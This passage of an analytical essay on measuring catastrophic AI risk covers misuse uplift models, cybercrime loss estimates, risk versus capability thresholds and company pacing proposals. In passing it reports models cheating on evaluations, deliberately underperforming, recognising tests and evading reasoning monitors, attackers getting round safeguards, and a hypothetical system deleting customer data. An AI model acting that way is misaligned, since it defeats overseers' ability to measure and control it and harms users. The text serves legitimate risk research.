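Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has 60 days. Without an assistant, the chance of success is 0.1%. With an assistant that has no safeguards, it is 0.5% after 60 days of work and 0.2% after 30. Now suppose the assistant has safeguards, and getting round them for 300 requests takes 30 days. At ten requests a day, those requests cover the remaining 30 days of work. The safeguards therefore reduce the chance of success from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the uplift from 0.4 percentage points to 0.1.

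The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can measure E(r) on its own system. Experts on the threat have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's willingness to spend time, because the developer can't measure these. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose values that make each one conservative. One of these assumptions is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out both the effect of safeguards that discourage people from trying at all and any increase in attempts caused by the assistant.

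The model can also help a developer plan its response when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a method for getting past every safeguard suddenly becomes available, but risk doesn't exceed the developer's limit until three months later because attack attempts take a long time. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would act in time. This result depends on example values, and Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also offers little reassurance about attacks that take only a few days.

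### From hacking scores to financial losses

Cybercrime has better records than bioterrorism, so it should be easier to link test scores to risk there. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tries to do this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it calculates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It estimates the chance of success from the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, such as getting into a network and moving between machines.

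The team first estimated the losses without AI, mostly from data that predates its widespread use by criminals. They then ranked the tasks in two benchmarks by difficulty. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given level.

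Nine of 43 invited cybersecurity experts provided estimates for calculating the risk of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level for each. They then discussed and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

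For the other eight kinds of attack, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, playing five different specialists. In the ransomware case, where both groups gave estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, which would mean that AI made attackers worse off.

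The results suggested that the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses for seven of the nine kinds of attack. Estimated losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools might hinder the attackers. Part of the fall also seems to be an artefact. The AI making the estimates often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which removed the rare, very large losses from the average. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but one in 20 costs $100 million. The average is about $6 million, but it falls to $1 million if an estimator leaves out the rare case.

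The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so the share of attempts that get help is set to 100% in the formula. Murray and colleagues considered this reasonable at the time because people could still get round the safeguards of leading models. The calculation also leaves out how defenders would respond. These two choices push the estimate up, but the calculation covers only nine kinds of attack, which are just part of cybercrime, and this pushes the estimate down. The total is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit.

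The weakest step is the one from benchmark score to risk factor. Murray and colleagues state that no objective data connect a benchmark score with a change in any risk factor, so the connection rests entirely on judgement. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends expert judgement by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on it to estimate the risks of power plants. But engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

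### Checking the estimates against events

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent check for models of catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even if the yearly risk of an AI-enabled epidemic were 1%, decades could pass without one. Five years without one would be about 95% likely at a yearly risk of 1% and 98.5% likely at 0.3%, so that record would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

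Researchers have checked some of the components. Most participants in the 2025 epidemic study expected AI to match the top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Participants in the follow-up instead overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. The virologists' median forecast was that 40% would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for the practised forecasters and an actual result of 5.2%. The groups were small, so the difference between virologists and forecasters may be partly chance. Still, participants underestimated AI on the test and overestimated novices with AI in the laboratory, so they may be wrong about how test results relate to laboratory success, which the risk estimate depends on.

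The follow-up also gives an indirect test of the conditional forecast. If matching the virologists raised the risk to 1.5%, forecasts made after o3 had done so should have been higher. Parry and colleagues surveyed their participants months later, with a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The two studies had different participants, and some of those in the second may not have known about o3's result. People may also attach much less importance to a test once an AI has passed it.

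Learning the trial's result changed the estimates only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Cyber estimates should be easier to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses show no such rise, reviewers know something is wrong. Smaller errors would be hard to detect because companies often conceal attacks, total losses can change sharply from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and incident databases seldom record whether an attacker used AI. As criminals come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without it for comparison.

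Some conclusions are much less sensitive to these problems than the totals. In the invented example, cutting the share of attempts that get help from 50% to 5% removes 90% of the extra deaths, whether there are two attempts a year or 200. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank protective measures in the same order, even if their totals differ. Agreement would be more reassuring if the models used different experts and data, since models built on the same guesses could all be wrong in the same way.

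*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved both how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk and how their results should be used in broader risk models.

### When there is no attacker

The formula works less well for harm that an AI system causes without a malicious user. An analyst can replace attempts with runs, and use the overall rate of harmful acts per run:

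harm per year = runs per year × overall rate of harmful acts × share that controls fail to stop × harm per act

In a hypothetical example, a company might run an AI system 100 million times a year, and in one run in a million the system might try to delete a customer's data to finish a job. If monitoring stops 90% of these 100 attempts, the company can expect ten deletions a year. It can take most of these figures from its own logs and later check the forecast against complaints.

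There is almost no basis for the same calculation when a system escapes its developer's control. There are patchy records of how often people attempt terrorism and crime, and that rate does not change completely when a developer releases a new model. How often a system does harm of its own accord depends on the system itself, and can change with the next round of training. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic begin a record of such harm, but they happened in hacking tests with filters switched off, and the harm was far short of catastrophic. Jackson and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues and no shared list of steps like the one for cyberattacks.

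Averages are also less informative for AI models than for terrorist groups. Terrorist groups make mostly separate decisions, but copies of one model share the same tendencies, and monitoring often has the same blind spots for all of them. A flaw that lets one copy past the controls could therefore let thousands past on the same day. An estimate of one harmful act a year might mean one act in most years, or none for 1,000 years and then 1,000 at once.

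## Whether a capability finding should be enough to act on

A developer with a worrying test result usually has to respond before anyone can estimate the risk well. It can run more tests, tighten filters, limit access, delay a release or stop training. More tests might take a few weeks of staff time, while abandoning a model would waste a large investment and lose whatever good the model would have done, so a finding that justifies more tests may not justify abandoning the model.

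### Two ways to set a limit

Developers and regulators can limit what a system is able to do or how much risk it creates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Companies had already begun to write capability thresholds into their policies. A risk threshold would instead limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a system raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points.

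Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled choice. Any company that releases a system accepts some risk, even if it never quantifies that risk. A stated limit on risk helps the company divide its safety effort sensibly between dangers, and makes it harder to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable all along. It also leaves the company free to choose how to stay under the limit.

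Their main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. Companies would also have an incentive to underestimate the risk, and somebody would have to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates should still inform those decisions, and could count for more as they improve. Regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because they have the most legitimate claim to do so.

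The invented figures from the outbreak example show how a risk limit could produce a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a system to add at most 100 expected deaths a year. There are 20 attempts a year, half of them get the system's help, and each success kills 10,000 people. The largest permitted gain in the chance of success is then:

100 / (20 × 0.5 × 10,000) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

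If attempts succeed 0.1% of the time without help, the limit on risk allows the system to raise that rate to 0.2%. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to a 0.2% chance of success. If stronger safeguards mean that only 5% of attempts get help, the permitted increase grows from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The same limit on risk therefore allows a better-protected system to be more capable.

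### The recommendation two years later

Companies adopted only part of this recommendation. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The three wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. None of the five policies stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place or described a process for producing such an estimate.

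At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to Koessler and colleagues, the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of use. Companies that did not name an acceptable level of risk therefore did not break their commitment.

Capabilities still seem easier to assess than risks, though by less than in 2024. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, and models sometimes underperform on purpose. But METR could identify the scoring choice that caused the problem and publish the result under each option. Nobody can do the same for most of the disagreement among forecasters about epidemics.

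The weakest part of the recommendation is the step from a risk limit to a capability threshold. In the example above, somebody has to know which test score corresponds to a 0.2% chance of success. Murray and colleagues tried to make a similar connection for cybercrime and found no objective data linking benchmark scores to any of their risk factors. Developers have set their capability thresholds largely by judgement, so an outsider can't infer from a threshold how much risk lies on either side of it.

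### Deciding without proof

A simple rule from decision theory can help to show when weak evidence is enough. Let p be the chance that a harm occurs and that a safety measure would have prevented it, L the size of the harm and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > C

Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion. A filter that costs $20 million is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.2%, and a delay that costs $500 million is worthwhile if it is above 5%. A capability finding that raises the probability from 0.1% to 1% would justify the filter but not the delay.

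One argument for acting on capability alone is that some harms and some decisions are irreversible. A company can lift an unnecessary restriction next month, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. This makes caution more attractive than the formula suggests, because a company that waits can still release later, when it knows more.

Evidence about a model's propensities also tends to go out of date faster than evidence about its capabilities. A new prompt or more training can change propensities, so a reassuring result may not apply to the version that people use next year, whereas a capability that testers have demonstrated rarely disappears.

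The standard of proof also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand very strong evidence before they regulate. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. They still see a need for evidence, and they want early rules to make companies and regulators look for it, for example by investigating and reporting on risks.

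This argument is strongest when the company that a rule would burden also controls the evidence. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can act, a developer benefits from testing less.

A well-known weakness of precaution is that a large enough harm seems to justify almost any measure. If the harm L is $10 trillion, the rule justifies the $500 million delay even at a probability of one in 20,000, which nobody can distinguish from one in two million. A sensible precautionary policy therefore needs some positive reason to believe that the harm could happen. A capability finding can provide that reason, and in Epoch AI's view the tests of Claude Opus 4 did.

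### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers have applied this reasoning by treating a model as dangerous when they cannot show that it isn't, so uncertainty leads to more protection. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, and again with Astra until tests confirmed the Critical rating.

The number of attempts needed depends on what a developer would accept as ruling a capability out. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below roughly 3/n. They need about 300 attempts without a success to exclude a success rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to exclude one in 1,000. With only ten attempts, as in AISI's simulated network attacks, ten failures would exclude only rates above about 26%. These limits apply only to the conditions tested, so better tools or prompts could still produce a success.

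A developer that ran ten attempts and one that ran 3,000 could both truthfully say that they had not ruled out a capability. That statement means little unless the developer specifies what success rate it is trying to exclude and with what confidence. Policies could require developers to report both without revealing hazardous details.

A precautionary rule gives developers a good reason to test, because a company that knows little about its model has to pay for safeguards unless it shows that the model lacks the capability. This incentive weakens once models are so capable that a properly run test could not rule the capability out. Every new flagship model would then get the same label, as has begun to happen with OpenAI's models in cybersecurity, and the label would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most protection.

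A cautious label is also only as useful as the measures that follow from it, which was the point of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### False alarms and lost benefits

Acting on capability alone will restrict some systems that would have done no harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models would be dangerous without extra protection, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be false positives.

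This could still be a good policy, depending on how much the response costs. Suppose each dangerous model, if left unprotected, has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If protecting the 45 dangerous models prevents all of these disasters, the benefit is $4.5 billion. The policy costs $2.8 billion at $20 million for each flagged model, which is less than the benefit, but $7 billion at $50 million each, which is more.

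Some of the people harmed by restrictions have nothing to do with the danger. The tighter limits on the GPT-6.2 models, for example, also hinder permitted security work. A vaccine researcher may be refused help because the same answer could assist an attacker. Delays to medical progress also harm people, although those people are harder to identify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei still concluded that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

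Critics who think thresholds are too strict and critics who think they are too lax both complain that nobody can show a threshold is in the wrong place if it has no stated level of risk. Collman and colleagues think thresholds are too lax. They expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's level of understanding, and they think existing policies express far too much confidence. They sometimes insert words that they think a company should have included. For example, Google DeepMind described its measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and Collman and colleagues change this to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks. The added word matters because tests can miss dangerous abilities, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

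Collman and colleagues also compare developers to people crossing a minefield, who should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for mines they can't detect. They think most policies do some of the first and almost none do the last. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They reply that poor understanding is a reason for a wide range of uncertainty, and that only an estimate showing that the risk is low would justify leaving persuasion out.

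They want companies to publish even guessed figures so that critics can challenge them. This is a reasonable request, but forecasters disagree so widely that a company could choose a convenient number and still be within the range of respectable opinion. Koessler and colleagues raised a similar worry about artificially low estimates. Published numbers would be more useful if people without a stake in the release produced or checked them.

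Developers and regulators may also rely on capability because it is easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this kind of compromise openly. They recommend using training compute only as an initial filter, because it is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk. Capability is a better guide but harder to measure, and risk itself is the hardest to measure. The compromise becomes a problem if people forget they made it, because a developer that puts all its effort into keeping a score below a threshold may neglect the safeguards and permissions that have more effect on the harm.

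### A limit on capability itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is stronger than a threshold that triggers safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

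Altman and Brockman write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For very capable systems, they reject the usual assumption in arguments about AI risk that a system with a dangerous ability is safe if it has no tendency to misuse it and nobody else can. If they are right, evidence about propensity could never be enough to show that such a system is safe, and a capability finding alone would be a reason to stop.

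The argument can mean two things. One is that people should not rely on a system they don't understand, because they could not verify its alignment. This version is about evidence, so better monitoring would weaken it. The other is that people would lose something even if the system always acted well. A patient who can't follow her excellent doctor's reasoning is still free to refuse treatment, but she has no basis for deciding when to refuse. If a whole society depended on a system in this way, its formal right to refuse might have little practical effect.

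One reply is that a perfectly aligned system would want people to stay in charge, so it would explain its plans, act slowly and accept correction. Whether that is enough depends on how much it can simplify its explanations before they stop being informative. Altman and Brockman do not settle this, and they leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Still, no propensity test is designed to detect the kind of harm at issue here.

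To set the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to this number, or 2 in this case, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

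OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal code. The third column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, calculated from these figures on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that appeared |
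|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in this number have come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to recognise tests more often and be harder to check with current methods. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they meet a concrete goal, such as finding a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

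Such a limit doesn't depend on a list of dangerous abilities, but Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the measure:

- Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after the initial training on text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
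- Nobody knows the lowest value that is possible, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The most serious problem with using perplexity as a limit is probably that it leaves out later training. Two developers could stop at the same perplexity, and one could then train its model to be much better at hacking without any change in its measured perplexity. The thresholds are also hard to space because the minimum is unknown. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would cover about a fifth of the remaining distance, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would cover half of it. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would become less cautious as perplexity fell.

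In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing AI but considers it much better than computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

The proposal is far from a working rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in shared limits. It says that pausing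 training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and common rules would place similar burdens on its rivals. That interest is a reason to look closely at the details, but rules that penalise the most careful company are a real problem.

### From thresholds to arguments

While these proposals developed, companies were already moving away from policies in which a test score alone determines what the company does next. Anthropic's March 2025 policy came closest to this approach. If a model reached certain thresholds for weapons or automated AI research, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections, and it committed to pause development if it could not. Collman and colleagues praised several parts of this policy but objected that Anthropic had removed an earlier promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

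In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular reports on the overall danger from its systems. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change weakened Anthropic's commitment to act on its risk assessments, even though it made those assessments fuller.

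A report of this kind can be more informative than a threshold because a developer that cannot exclude a capability has to argue from other evidence, such as how well its safeguards resist attack, how rarely the model misbehaves in realistic tests and how quickly staff would notice if it did. Readers can examine each part of the argument separately and see which one supports most of the conclusion. OpenAI defended the Astra release this way, and much of the support came from comparisons with an earlier model.

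But a long argument gives its writer more room to reach the preferred answer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the published risk reports, partly because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. He doubts that any law could specify such reports in a way that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. A fixed threshold is crude, but if it is set at 60%, a company can't easily explain away a score of 62%.

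Safety cases have the same problem, because developers usually write their own. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how outsiders and colleagues should attack each other's safety cases before anyone uses a new model, including inside the company. OpenAI began rewriting its safety policy after the Hugging Face break-in. Its November proposals are for industry-wide standards and do not replace that policy.

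European rules combine both approaches. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU's AI Act calls for risk management that takes severity and probability into account. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks them to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add propensities and risk estimates. It also treats a model's propensities and the circumstances in which people use it as sources of risk. In practice, a signatory must state a capability level but not how many deaths or how much damage it would accept.

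### The power to block a model

On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei proposed principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI. For example, whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. On this view, we can infer little about risk from a capability finding alone, but capability would still have an important role in the law. Under his proposal, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if the models lacked matching safeguards.

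His other principles include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. This would slow development without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures voluntarily. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay, which Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to La Nación, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to research the abilities of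 the next one. Amodei said that no safety incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, so Anthropic acted without waiting for a dangerous finding. A company that controls its own schedule can do this, but it is difficult to require of a rival.

Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. A promise like this is hard for outsiders to check, because they can't tell what evidence would change the company's mind.

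A legal capability threshold would be easier to check, but regulators would still have to decide which safeguards each capability requires. If they demanded proof that nothing could go wrong, no system above the threshold would qualify. If they accepted any safeguard that improved on the previous model's, total risk could grow even as safeguards improved slightly with each model. Koessler and colleagues' recommendation would help, because a regulator that first decided how much risk to accept would have a standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.
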